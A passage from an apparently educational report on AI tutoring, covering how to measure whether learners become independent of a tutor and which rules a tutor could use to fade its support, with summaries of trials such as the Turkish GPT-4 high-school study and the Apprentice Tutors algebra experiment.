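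Spelling is the hardest skill to decide on. If she still struggled with everyday words, she would have less attention left for her argument, and the teacher could set a separate target for those words, with short, regular practice. If her school examines spelling without a spell checker, that also changes what she should be able to do alone.

The tutor could in principle keep supporting structure, since plenty of adults write reports from templates. But she needs to recognise when a template doesn't suit what she has to say, and she will use the same few patterns when she speaks. Woollaston and colleagues describe an AI tutor that provides paragraph structures at first and removes the template for an essay's final paragraphs. That is a reasonable way to start, but she can still imitate her earlier paragraphs, so her teacher needs a new essay to find out whether she can plan one alone.

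Constructing an argument is the strongest candidate for what the learner should be able to do alone. By Perkins's rule, she should do it herself because knowing what makes a good reason guides almost every sentence she writes. The tutor can help while she is learning, perhaps by playing a neighbour who would lose a parking space, but she should eventually think of such a neighbour without help.

When fact-checking, a learner can rely on a tool to find a source but must decide alone whether it supports the claim. For example, a student checking a claim about traffic near schools may always use a search engine to find a report. If she then asks the AI tool that supplied the claim whether the report supports it, the tool may repeat its mistake.

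The teacher sets the test for three weeks after the last lesson. The girl has an hour to answer a new question, whether the school should ban phones at lunchtime. She can use a spelling checker that cannot rewrite sentences and three short articles, one of which reports on much older students, but no tutor or other AI tool. She should state a clear position, give two reasons in a sensible order, answer one objection and make only claims that the articles support. She is allowed to keep using help to find sources, so the teacher checks that skill on another day, with the search engine available.

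In this invented case, the learner takes a clear side and gives two well-ordered reasons. She leaves out the article about older students and explains that they have different rules at lunchtime. The checker flags nine words, and she corrects them all. But she never mentions the pupils who use their phones to arrange a lift home, or any other objection. For her next essay, the tutor should stop offering paragraph plans and keep helping her to imagine someone who disagrees.

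## Measuring whether the learner has become independent

A girl adds nine out of ten pairs of fractions correctly with her AI tutor open. She may know how to add fractions, but the tutor gave her hints, she had seen the method a few minutes earlier, and every problem needed that same method, so she never had to choose one. These aids could also explain her score, and she won't have them in a test next month.

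Psychologists distinguish performance, which is what a learner does during practice, from learning, which is the change that lasts. Performance can improve while learning stays the same or even declines.

### An unassisted test after a delay

The strongest measure of independence is an unassisted test on new problems, given some weeks after the last lesson, with a comparison group that practised without the tutor. The delay gives learners time to forget anything they retained only briefly. Because the problems are new, learners have to work out the answers instead of recalling them.

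A comparison group shows how much pupils would have learned without the tutor. Suppose a class's average rises from 40 to 60 per cent during a month with an AI tutor. If a similar class doing ordinary homework rises from 40 to 58, only two of the 20 points can be credited to the tutor. The classes have to be alike at the start, and the best way to achieve that is to choose at random who gets the tutor. If pupils choose for themselves, the keener ones may pick the tutor, and they would have improved faster anyway.

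Even a good test of this kind measures only part of independence. A pupil can pass it with a memorised procedure. Because the teacher picks the problems, the test also does not show whether she could decide what to study next.

### The Turkish high-school trial

The best-known trial of AI tutoring meets all of these conditions except the delay. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11 at a Turkish high school. In autumn 2023, about fifty classes each had four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, pupils practised, and then they sat an exam without any aids. Each exam problem resembled one of the practice problems, so the exam tested near transfer.

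The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice, using a procedure constrained by a limited number of laptops. The school had already placed pupils in classes at random, except in the honours classes, which the main analysis left out. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had the correct solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem. Its instructions were to give as little information as possible at first, more if the pupil still struggled, and never the full solution.

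The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* reports the textbook group's average score and the estimated effect of each tutor. Adding each effect to that average gives these results.

| Score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without help | Practice minus exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 | −3.7 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 | +15.4 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 | +32.8 |

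Pupils using GPT Base scored 48 per cent higher in practice than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the GPT Base pupils scored 17 per cent lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor pupils scored about the same as it.

The 17 per cent loss is relative to a low average and amounts to 5.4 points out of 100, with a plausible range of about 1 to 10 points. A simpler, preregistered comparison put the loss at 3.5 points, or about 11 per cent. For GPT Tutor, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of three points to a gain of two, so the trial found no sign that the better tutor taught pupils more than a textbook did.

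Pupils did not notice the loss. In a survey after each exam, those who had used GPT Base thought they had learned as much and done as well as the textbook group. Those who had used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam, although they had not. In return for AI help, the GPT Base group was willing to give up about two more minutes of exam time than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group about four more.

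GPT Base was right only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. Even so, the evidence suggests that pupils scored lower on the exam because they had copied its answers, rather than because it had taught them bad mathematics. Their most common opening message was some version of "What is the answer?" If pupils had absorbed its faulty reasoning, they should have done worse on the matching exam problems, but Bastani and colleagues found no clear sign of that. Pupils who were following the working should also have caught arithmetic errors more easily than errors of reasoning, but both kinds lowered practice scores by similar amounts.

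The trial's design has several strengths. Graders did not know the pupils, marks counted towards pupils' grades, and absence rates were similar in all three groups. When a class missed its AI session, for example because the laptops came late, the researchers still counted it in its assigned group, which kept the comparison random. But GPT Tutor had both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them, while GPT Base had neither, so the trial cannot separate the effects of the two. The exam also came straight after practice, so we don't know how large the differences would have been a month later.

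### Why the gap between assisted and unassisted scores misleads

A pupil's assisted score minus her unassisted score is an imperfect measure of her dependence on the tutor, because it also changes when the tutor changes. If she solves nine problems with the tutor and four without it, she seems to depend on it heavily, but part of that gap reflects how good the tutor is. Suppose a pupil takes tests of ten equally hard problems, with and without the tutor, three times in a year.

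| Invented pupil | With the tutor | Alone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| March, after the company installs a better model | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| June, after more lessons | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The gap between the number of problems the pupil solves with the tutor and the number she solves alone grows from two in January to five in March, although she solves no fewer alone. By June she can solve two more alone than in January, yet the gap is four, twice what it was then. The company could eliminate the gap by making the tutor useless.

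The same thing happened in Turkey. The gap was 15.4 points with GPT Base and 32.8 with GPT Tutor, so ranking the tutors by this gap would have favored GPT Base, which lowered exam scores. The textbook group had no AI to depend on, but it still had a gap of −3.7 points because the practice problems and the exam were not equally hard.

A school should compare a pupil's unassisted score with those of similar pupils who did not have the tutor. Her assisted score matters only for skills she may keep using support for.

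### Learning the next topic without the tutor

The learning researchers John Bransford and Daniel Schwartz argued in 1999 that tests usually measure learning too narrowly. They called the standard format "sequestered problem solving" because it cuts people off from books, colleagues and second chances, much as a court may isolate a jury. They proposed also testing "preparation for future learning", or how well people learn something new when given the chance.

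In one example, fifth-graders and college students had to plan how to save bald eagles from extinction. Both groups wrote poor plans, so on a standard test, the older students' schooling would have appeared to have done little for them. But when the groups listed the questions they would want to research, the college students were better prepared to learn what they did not know. They asked about the ecosystem that eagles depend on, while the younger children mostly asked about individual eagles, such as what they eat.

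To test this with fractions, a teacher could give pupils who haven't studied subtracting fractions the same one-page explanation of it. Without a tutor, they would have fifteen minutes with the page and five problems to solve. A pupil who understands why thirds and halves both become sixths can use the page quickly, but one who memorised the steps for addition may have to start again. The trial by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi came close to this by scoring the first question of the next unit, but a single question cannot show how well a pupil learns from an explanation.

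This measure reflects independence better than a test on the old topic, since a pupil who directs her own study will keep encountering new material. It ranks below the delayed test because its results are harder to interpret. A weak reader may fail because she struggles to read the page, and a pupil whose brother has already shown her subtraction may succeed without using the page. The measure also doesn't show whether a pupil would have looked for an explanation herself, because the teacher gave her one.

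### Persistence on hard problems

A pupil who can learn from a page still has to keep going when it confuses her. Her persistence can be measured without the tutor by recording how long she works on a hard problem, how many different approaches she tries and whether she skips it.

For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people in the US through Prolific, a paid research website. In three experiments, they randomly assigned some people to work with an assistant built on GPT-5, a newer model than the one in the Turkish trial, and the rest to work without AI. The assistant already had access to the problem, so people could get the solution by typing "answer?". After 10 to 15 minutes at most, the researchers removed the assistant and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and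 neither skips nor wrong answers affected their pay.

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct alone, after AI | Correct alone, no AI before | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large difference in the first experiment is unreliable. Liu and colleagues dropped people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but the assistant could help weak participants reach three. The final sample left out 6 of the 191 people in the AI group and 43 of the 163 in the other group, which probably left the AI group with more people who struggled with fractions.

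In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on a short test taken before anyone had AI, and the two groups then lost similar shares of participants. They also gave people without AI a panel of worked examples and removed it before the final problems, so that both groups lost a form of help. The difference in accuracy shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping shrank to three points. The skipping difference could easily be chance. The reading experiment found clearer differences in both accuracy and skipping, but with far fewer people.

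The evidence that brief AI help lowers accuracy straight afterwards is fairly good, but the evidence on persistence is weaker. The two measures also overlap because skipped problems counted as wrong, so the extra skips could account for up to about half of the drop in accuracy in each experiment.

How people used the assistant may matter more than whether they had it. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as people without AI, and those who ignored the assistant solved 89 per cent. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may reflect the kind of people in each group. The groups scored about equally on the short test at the start, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

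All of these participants were paid adults with nothing to gain from a right answer. A child who cares about her mark might persist longer, or might be more upset when the help stops. One of the three final fraction problems was also an exact repeat from practice, and the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

Persistence can also be a misleading measure in a classroom. A pupil who skips a problem may be right that she doesn't know enough to solve it, and another may spend twenty minutes repeating a method that cannot work. A teacher should treat a change of approach as a better sign of independence than extra time spent.

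### Calibration

A pupil needs an accurate idea of what she can do to know when to continue and when to ask for help. Her calibration error is the score she predicts minus the score she gets. If she expects nine out of ten and gets six, her error is +3, and she may stop studying too early. An error of −3, such as expecting four and getting seven, may lead her to keep asking for help she no longer needs.

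A class average can hide both overconfidence and underconfidence. If one pupil is three points too confident, another is three points too doubtful and a third is exactly right, the average error is zero. A school should also average the size of the errors, ignoring their direction, which here gives two points.

The Turkish survey is related evidence, although pupils rated themselves on a five-step scale after the exam instead of predicting a score. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor rated themselves higher than the textbook group did for the same results. Liu and colleagues suggest that people who rarely work alone never find out what they are capable of, and so give up sooner. That is plausible, but they did not measure it.

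A learner can be well calibrated and still know very little. A pupil who expects to get one fraction problem right out of ten, and does, has a calibration error of zero. Calibration is therefore only useful alongside the test score.

### Help per problem over time

The amount of help a pupil takes per problem is the weakest of these measures, but the easiest to collect, because a tutor can record it automatically. If she needed three hints per problem in September and one in November, she may be learning. But the November problems may have been easier, or she may have got help elsewhere, and one hint that gives away the answer is more help than three that point to a mistake. A better measure than the number of hints is the most specific level of help she needed, on Wood's scale from a general remark to a demonstration. The tutor should also return to problems of the same difficulty at intervals,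 so that the comparison is fair.

Message counts can mislead, because a pupil who wants the answer needs only one message to get it. In the Turkish data, the most common opening message from pupils using GPT Tutor had become an attempted answer by the fourth session, while pupils using GPT Base were still mostly asking for the solution or pasting in the question. Yet the GPT Tutor pupils sent more messages per problem than the GPT Base pupils, and the number grew over the four sessions. Judged by message count alone, they were becoming more dependent.

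### Newer models and larger groups

The experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT Base's mistakes were not the main reason it harmed pupils in the Turkish trial. Their assistant had the correct solutions from the start, and participants' accuracy still fell once it was gone. Models have become much better at school mathematics since the trial, but that alone has probably not solved the problem.

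Other results with newer models are better. Unassisted scores rose in the university trials by Contractor and Reyes, whose students had access to GPT-4o, and by Li and colleagues. gentic.news' *GPT-4o Tutor Boosts High School Test Scores by 0.15 Standard Deviations* reports a gain among high-school students in a randomised trial of a tutor that chose problems for each student. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools many studies, found no significant difference in learning between versions of the model, even though GPT-4 reasons better than its predecessor. How the tutor helps and what learners ask of it probably matter more than how capable the model is.

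Trials like these last hours or weeks. To study changes over years, researchers have to use records of what students did by choice, which are weaker evidence about causes. For example, Rismanchian and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, and McGraw Hill used ALEKS records from 2015 to 2025 to compare students before and after ChatGPT's release. Their finding that supervised college students became worse at word problems depends on that comparison.

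Their model estimates how much the log-odds of a correct answer to a word problem changed each quarter after the release, relative to a graph problem. For supervised students, the estimate is −0.026 a quarter, or −0.286 over eleven quarters. Since e^−0.286 is about 0.75, this is the 25 per cent fall in the relative odds.

The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, because nobody randomly assigned students to use AI or avoid it. Rismanchian and colleagues did remove one source of bias. The placement test normally chooses each question according to the student's earlier answers, so stronger and weaker students see different problems. But one question in 30 is assigned at random, regardless of those answers, and they used only these questions to measure what students remembered.

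The figures on study time and test results also come from different groups of students, so the study cannot show whether the students who rushed their homework were the ones who failed tests. Earlier trends support the researchers' account of study time. Before ChatGPT, high-school and college students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems, so the later speedup reversed the earlier trend.

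The fall in supervised scores and the rise in unsupervised ones could also have separate causes. Students who use a chatbot during an unsupervised test will score higher whatever they know, so those scores are weak evidence of why supervised scores fell. Weaker reading among students who missed school during the pandemic might have hurt word problems more than graphs. AI use during study is still the likelier explanation, because students also spent less time studying word problems. According to FutureEd's *From the Field*, the study appeared as a working paper without peer review.

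A study of younger learners had similar results. According to *The 50 Percent Problem*, an essay on the research, David Strömberg, Victor Lei and Yanhui Wu followed about 27,000 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 who used AI as they wished. The Decoder's *A 26,000 student study shows AI's hidden learning cost* reports estimated losses of about 5 per cent for pupils who used AI up to an hour a week and 30 per cent for those who used it five hours or more. Pupils in lower secondary school lost more than older ones. Pupils who were already falling behind may have used AI more, which would exaggerate the pattern, although the top third of pupils had the largest estimated losses.

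The estimated loss shrank from about 25 per cent in early 2023 to 16 per cent by June 2025, including among pupils who had used AI from early on. Better models could explain the change, or pupils and teachers may have learned to use them more sensibly. The Decoder also reports that the loss took two full years to appear. If so, a test three weeks after a lesson would miss much of it. Neither this study nor the ALEKS data covered tutors designed for teaching, so they are better evidence about unrestricted chatbots than about a tutor that gives hints.

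### A test plan for a school

A school cannot reproduce ten years of records, but it can run a small randomised trial of its own tutor. The main difficulty is recruiting enough pupils. If the smallest effect worth finding is d standard deviations, a trial with two separate groups needs about 16/d² pupils in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. The loss with GPT Base was about 0.2 standard deviations, so detecting an effect that small takes about 400 pupils in each group.

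The school needs fewer pupils if each one takes part in both conditions. Suppose it has 100 ten-year-olds who are about to study fractions and then angles. It randomly assigns half of them to practise fractions with the tutor and angles without it, and the other half to do the opposite. The school now needs about 16(1 − r)/d² pupils in total, where r is the correlation between pupils' scores on the two topics. If r is 0.6, 100 pupils are enough to detect an effect of about 0.25. Detecting an effect of 0.2 takes 160, so the school might ask a neighbouring school to join. If the tutor changes how pupils study in general, it will also affect their work on the topic they practise without it, making the two conditions look more alike than they are.

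Pupils in the control group do the same problems for the same number of minutes, with a sheet of worked solutions and their usual teacher instead of the tutor. Without this comparison, a good result might only show that extra practice helps.

**Timing.** Pupils take a short test on both topics before the lessons start. Each topic takes three weeks, and pupils take the unassisted test three weeks after the topic's last lesson. They can't use the tutor for that topic in between. The school repeats the unassisted test at the end of the year, in case a difference appears late or fades.

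Pupils take the test under adult supervision, with pencil, paper and whatever else the target allows. They read through ten new problems and predict how many they will get right before solving them. They then get two harder problems, which they may stop working on at any time as long as they show what they tried. On another day, they get a page explaining a related topic they have not studied, with five problems. The person marking the papers does not know which pupils had the tutor. The school should decide in advance that the score on the ten problems is the main result, so that nobody can later pick whichever measure looks best.

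The school tests every pupil and counts her in the group she was randomly assigned to, even if she stopped using the tutor after two days. Leaving out the pupils who stopped would compare the tutor's most willing users with everyone in the other group. Some pupils will still miss the test, and the school should offer them another date, then check how much any results still missing could change the comparison. For example, one group of 50 pupils had the tutor for fractions and another group of 50 did not. In the tutor group, 40 pupils took the test and 28 passed, or 70 per cent. In the other group, 48 took it and 31 passed, or 65 per cent. If all ten missing pupils in the tutor group would have failed and both missing pupils in the other group would have passed, the pass rates become 56 per cent with the tutor and 66 per cent without it.

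The trial shows whether the tutor helped on average. To judge whether a particular pupil still needs the tutor, the teacher can look at how much the pupil used it in the last week of lessons, together with the pupil's two test results.

| Tutor use in the last week | Test before lessons | Test three weeks after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Failed | Passed | She no longer needs it for these problems |
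| Low | Passed | Passed | She never needed it for them |
| Low | Failed | Failed | She gave up, or got answers elsewhere |
| High | Failed | Passed | She can work alone but still likes using it |
| High | Failed | Failed | She still needs help, or the tutor is teaching her badly |

Homework can help explain why a pupil who rarely used the tutor failed. If most of it is blank, she has probably given up, and the teacher should find out what put her off. If it is complete and correct, she is probably getting the answers from another chatbot or a person, and the teacher can check by asking her to solve one of the problems at her desk.

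## Choosing a rule for when support is reduced

The tutor must decide during the lesson whether to draw the chocolate bar for the next sum, so it needs a rule based on what the learner does in that lesson. A test three weeks after the last lesson comes too late to inform the decision.

Human tutors mostly decide by intuition when to reduce support, and Wood thinks that holding back is one of the hardest parts of their job. When a child doesn't do what the tutor suggests, the tutor feels an urge to do it for her. Wood suspects that resisting this urge all day is what wears out teachers of young children. Software has no such urge, but someone has to specify when it should hold back.

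The designer also has to choose which help to reduce. LearnLab's *Fading*, a short guide from a research centre in Pittsburgh, lists several options. A tutor can stop filling in some steps of a solution, give feedback later, leave longer gaps between problems of the same kind, or move from a concrete picture to an abstract statement. Most experiments on fading have varied the number of steps the tutor fills in.

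### A fixed schedule

A fixed schedule reduces help after a set number of problems or days. The tutor might show every step in the first three fraction sums, half the steps in the next three and none after that. One program gave high-school students sentence starters, then a simple prompt and finally no help, on the same timetable for everyone.

This rule uses no information about the learner, so it avoids errors from misinterpreting her answers, and a teacher can plan lessons around it. But it suits only pupils who learn at the speed the designer expected. A girl who still needs an explanation of what a third is will lose the drawing on the same day as a classmate who stopped needing it a week earlier.

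### Success or failure on the last step

Wood's contingent shift rule moves help down a level after a success and up a level after a failure. To apply it, a tutor needs to know only how much help the learner just had and whether she succeeded. Wood and Wood add that when a learner has needed a great deal of help with one problem, a human tutor may offer some with the next before she asks.

The rule's weakness is that it uses only the result of the latest step. Suppose a pupil always succeeds when the tutor points at the right part of the problem (level 3) and always fails when it gives only a verbal hint (level 2). The tutor drops to level 2 after each success and returns to level 3 after each failure, so after 20 steps she has failed ten times and the tutor is still alternating between the two levels. If the tutor waits for two successes in a row before reducing help, she fails on one step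 in three instead of one in two, but support fades more slowly for a pupil who was ready after one success.

Waiting for two correct answers in a row also makes a pupil less likely to lose help because of lucky guesses. Under the original rule, a pupil who is guessing, with a one in five chance of being right, would lose some help after 20 per cent of her first attempts. She would guess correctly twice in a row only 4 per cent of the time.

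Both versions require the tutor to recognise a success, which is easy when the pupil types 5/6 into a box but harder when she explains her thinking in a sentence.

### An estimate of mastery

A tutor with a longer memory can use the pupil's whole record. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the best-known method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, in 1994. It assumes that a pupil either has a skill or lacks it, and keeps a running estimate, m, of the probability that she has it. The method needs a starting value for m and three other numbers:

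- g (guess) is the chance of a correct answer from a pupil who lacks the skill.
- s (slip) is the chance of a wrong answer from a pupil who has it.
- t (learning) is the chance that a pupil who lacks the skill acquires it while working on the problem.

After each answer, the tutor first works out k, the probability that the pupil already had the skill when she answered.

After a correct answer: k = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g]

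After a wrong answer: k = ms / [ms + (1 − m)(1 − g)]

It then allows for what she may have learned from the problem:

New m = k + (1 − k)t

Suppose the tutor starts with m = 0.30, g = 0.20, s = 0.10 and t = 0.15, and the pupil answers correctly. The chance that she had the skill and used it properly is 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27. The chance that she lacked it and guessed is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. So k is 0.27/0.41, or about 0.66. Adding 15 per cent of the remaining 0.34 gives a new estimate of 0.71. A second correct answer raises it to 0.93.

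The designer still needs a rule that turns the estimate, m, into an amount of help. One option is for the tutor to show a share of the steps equal to one minus m. In a 12-step problem, the pupil sees about eight steps at the start, three after her first correct answer and one after her second.

Those figures are right only if she answered without help. Suppose that before her first answer, the tutor gave her a hint that would let 60 per cent of pupils without the skill answer correctly. With g = 0.60, the same correct answer raises the estimate only to 0.48, so the tutor should show six steps next instead of three. A tutor that doesn't adjust its estimates for hints will therefore withdraw support too early from the pupils who have relied on it most.

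| Two correct answers in a row, starting from 0.30 | Estimate after the first | Estimate after the second | Steps shown next, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hints | 0.71 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Hint before the first answer only | 0.48 | 0.84 | 2 |
| Hint before both answers | 0.48 | 0.65 | 4 |

Changing g only partly solves the problem. If the tutor hands over the solution, a pupil without the skill is as likely to enter the right answer as a pupil with it, so a correct answer is no evidence of mastery and k stays equal to m. But the last formula still adds 15 per cent of the remaining doubt to the estimate, as if the pupil learned something from every problem. After ten handovers the estimate has risen from 0.30 to 0.86, although the pupil has never shown that she has the skill. A designer should set t to zero, or close to it, for any problem the tutor solved.

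How often a pupil asks for help can also be useful evidence of what the pupil knows. In Wood and Wood's study of 42 pupils, time per action, number of errors and number of help requests together accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in scores on an algebra test taken beforehand. These pupils chose when to ask for help, so the same weighting of the three measures might not suit a tutor that offers help unprompted.

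The method has other limits. Somebody has to estimate the four numbers for each skill, ideally from the records of many earlier pupils. The standard version assumes that pupils never forget, so an estimate of 0.93 before the summer holiday is still 0.93 in September. The method also needs separate skills with answers that a program can mark, so it suits fractions but is mostly unsuited to persuasive essays.

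### The learner's own choice

The tutor can instead start with little help and let the learner ask for more, or start with a lot and let her turn it off. The tutor then needs no model of what she knows. She may also know things the tutor cannot observe, for example that her teacher explained common denominators that morning.

Learners may misjudge how much help they need or click through the hints to get the answer. A less obvious problem is that they never have to give up any help. A pupil can open all 12 steps on every problem all year, and her marks in the program will look excellent.

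### What happens when the steps disappear

The strongest evidence for fading comes from worked examples, which show a problem with its full solution. For 1/2 + 1/3, the solution has three steps, which are to choose sixths as the common denominator, rewrite the fractions as 3/6 and 2/6, and add them. In the next example, the pupil does the addition herself. In the one after that, she also rewrites the fractions, and finally she gets only the problem.

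In 2003, Alexander Renkl and Robert Atkinson described this transition from studying examples to solving problems. They were addressing the difficulty that novices usually learn more from studying solutions than from struggling with problems, but eventually need to solve problems themselves. A gap in the solution also gives the learner a reason to explain the missing step to herself, which many learners don't do when they read a complete solution.

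Ron Salden, Vincent Aleven and two colleagues tested whether the timing of fading should depend on the student. In a laboratory experiment and a classroom experiment, they compared three versions of a geometry tutor. One gave students problems with the usual hints and feedback, one added worked examples that faded on a fixed schedule, and one faded the examples according to how well each student seemed to understand them. Students learned most with adaptive fading, less with the fixed schedule and least with problems alone. This design is more informative than comparing a faded scaffold with no scaffold, because all three groups had a working tutor and the two example groups differed in the fading rule. But geometry problems have clear steps, and the tutor was programmed with all of them in advance.

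Another reason to fade support, apart from concerns about dependence, is that the same help can benefit a novice but hold back someone who knows more. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. In experiments by Slava Kalyuga and colleagues on topics such as relay circuits, worked examples stopped helping as learners gained knowledge and often made their results worse. The usual explanation is that learners who already have a method must spend attention reconciling it with the one on the screen. The evidence for this explanation comes largely from learners' own ratings of mental effort, and boredom or lower motivation might account for some of the effect.

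The reversal may come later, or not at all, in subjects with less fixed methods. In a 2013 study by Fleurie Nievelstein and colleagues, worked examples helped both beginning and advanced law students learn to reason about cases. A tutor should therefore keep providing model arguments for essays longer than it keeps providing common denominators for fraction problems.

### A large review that found no advantage

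These experiments favour fading, especially adaptive fading, but the largest pooled analysis does not. *Synthesizing Results From Empirical Research on Computer-Based Scaffolding in STEM Education* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2016) combined 333 results from 144 experiments in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, with learners ranging from primary pupils to adults. Software scaffolds raised scores by an average of 0.46 standard deviations, but it made no significant difference whether the support changed over time or what made it change.

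| How the support changed | Results | Average gain, in standard deviations | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed the same | 216 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.52 |
| It only decreased | 12 | 0.62 | 0.38 to 0.87 |
| It only increased | 62 | 0.46 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
| It increased and decreased | 43 | 0.50 | 0.36 to 0.63 |

The reason for changing support made no significant difference either. The average gain was 0.47 when changes depended on the learner's performance, 0.45 when the learner chose them, and 0.62 when they followed a fixed schedule, though the last average is based on only 13 results.

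One reason for the null result is that only 12 results tested fading alone, so fading could be much better than constant support or slightly worse. The group's earlier analyses show how easily such comparisons change. *A Preliminary Meta-analysis On the Influence of Scaffolding Characteristics* (Belland, Walker and colleagues, 2014) covered 35 studies and found that adapting support to performance beat reducing it on a fixed schedule. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* (2015) found that leaving support in place beat a fixed schedule. In the full analysis, fixed schedules had the highest average.

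The comparison is also indirect. Each experiment compared learners who had a scaffold with learners who did not, and the analysis then compared the gains across experiments. Studies with and without fading might differ in their subjects, ages and tests, and any of these differences could hide the effect of the fading rule. The categories overlap too, because many of the adaptive scaffolds belonged to tutoring programs that also let students ask for hints, and the analysis counted these as performance-based.

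The analysis covered only cognitive outcomes, such as tests of knowledge and problem solving, and did not measure whether learners could direct their own study afterwards. It therefore counts against the claim that software has to fade its support in order to teach, but it does not show that fading is useless for independence.

Research on AI tutors has not yet filled this gap. Melanou and Beege had 175 first-semester university students work with an AI tutor for one four-hour session. Some had a template for writing prompts and guidance on refining and reflecting, some had only the template, and some had neither. All three groups learned about the same amount. Each student kept the same level of support throughout, so the study compared amounts of support, not ways of reducing it. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing*, a nine-week study of coaching for people writing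 in a second language, compared kinds of prompt but did not vary how fast they faded.

### Three interfaces in a college algebra course

*Static, Dynamic, or Adaptive?* (Reddig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared constant support, support set by a mastery estimate and support chosen by the learner, all within one program. The 110 participants were taking College Algebra in Georgia's technical college system, where many students are adults with jobs and families. The program, Apprentice Tutors, marks every step, gives hints on request and uses Bayesian Knowledge Tracing to estimate mastery. It was optional, and another 276 students in the same classes never used it.

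When a student first logged in, the program randomly assigned her to one of three interfaces, which she kept for the semester.

- **Full.** The student saw a box for every step and had to fill in all of them. A factoring problem could have between 10 and 20 boxes.
- **Adaptive.** The student began with every step. As her estimated mastery rose, the program hid more of them, starting from the end, though it always kept the box for the final answer. At 25 per cent mastery she saw the first 75 per cent of the steps, and at 75 per cent mastery she saw the first 25 per cent. She could reopen hidden steps.
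- **On-demand.** The student saw only the box for the final answer and a button that revealed the next step. If she opened a step, she had to complete it.

| Interface | Average course grade | Estimated effect on grade, compared with full (plausible range) | Extra problems completed, compared with full | Chance of finishing a problem once started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | about 65% | – | – | 35% |
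| Adaptive | about 76% | +7.6 points (−0.4 to 15.6) | 68 (could be chance) | 50% |
| On-demand | about 79% | +9.8 points (1.7 to 18.0) | 239 | 65% |

The estimated effects are smaller than the gaps between the average grades because the statistical model adjusts for differences between the nine course sections. The on-demand advantage is statistically significant, but the adaptive advantage is just short of significance (p = 0.062).

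The trial was too small to establish that on-demand help worked better than adaptive help. The two estimates are only 2.2 points apart, and a trial with about 36 students in each group can reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. Both alternatives probably worked better than showing every step.

Reddig and colleagues think that on-demand students earned better grades mainly because they practised more. In earlier focus groups, students had found the long lists of boxes overwhelming. In the trial, the full interface had the most dropouts, and students using it were much less likely to finish long factoring problems than short problems on exponents. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, greater use of the tutor, measured by problems completed, accounted for 28 per cent of the on-demand advantage.

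"Mainly" is too strong because that figure leaves most of the advantage unexplained, and its plausible range runs from just below zero to 137 per cent. The trial randomised the interfaces but not the number of problems, so a student's determination could have raised both her problem count and her grade.

There are other explanations for the rest. The course's exams did not break problems into steps, so the on-demand interface let students practice in the exam format. Many students had also studied algebra at school and may have needed a refresher more than a full set of steps. Errors fell faster with practice in the adaptive and on-demand groups than in the full group, but it is hard to tell whether this reflects better learning, because the interfaces had different numbers of boxes in which to make a mistake and so many students abandoned the full one.

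The adaptive interface also had avoidable faults. It looked exactly like the full interface on the first problem, so it was just as likely to put students off. It used the same starting values for every skill because the researchers had no data to fit them until the experiment was over. With the one-minus-mastery rule, raising the starting estimate from 0.30 to 0.60 would cut the number of steps first shown in a 12-step problem from eight to five, which might suit adults who partly remember the topic.

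The program's most serious fault was averaging mastery over all the skills in a problem. A student who has completely mastered the first six steps of a 12-step problem and none of the last six would average 50 per cent, so the program would show her the six steps she can already do and hide the six she can't. The trial is therefore a weak test of adaptive fading. A fairer test would estimate each skill separately and hide only the steps the student has mastered.

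The results also come from a narrow setting, in which one instructor taught all nine sections and only students who chose to open the tutor took part. Keeping a child from leaving matters less when her teacher sets aside time for the tutor, so that part of the on-demand advantage might shrink. The course grade reflects exams taken outside the tutor, but the researchers did not add a delayed test of the skills the tutor taught. The paper's counts are also slightly inconsistent, since the group sizes add up to 109 but the grade models use 115 records.

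### Matching the rule to the learner and the task

No experiment with children has compared all four rules, so any recommendation has to combine the evidence above with judgement about the information available to each rule.

| Learner and task | Suggested rule | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-year-old who is new to fractions | Success and failure, with two successes before each reduction | It works from the first lesson and needs no past data |
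| A class practising many similar sums | A mastery estimate for each skill | There are enough answers to estimate from |
| A 12-year-old learning to plan essays | A schedule over several essays, which the teacher can change | She writes too few essays for a reliable estimate |
| An adult refreshing her algebra by choice | Her own choice, starting with little help | She knows some of it already and may leave if the task looks long |

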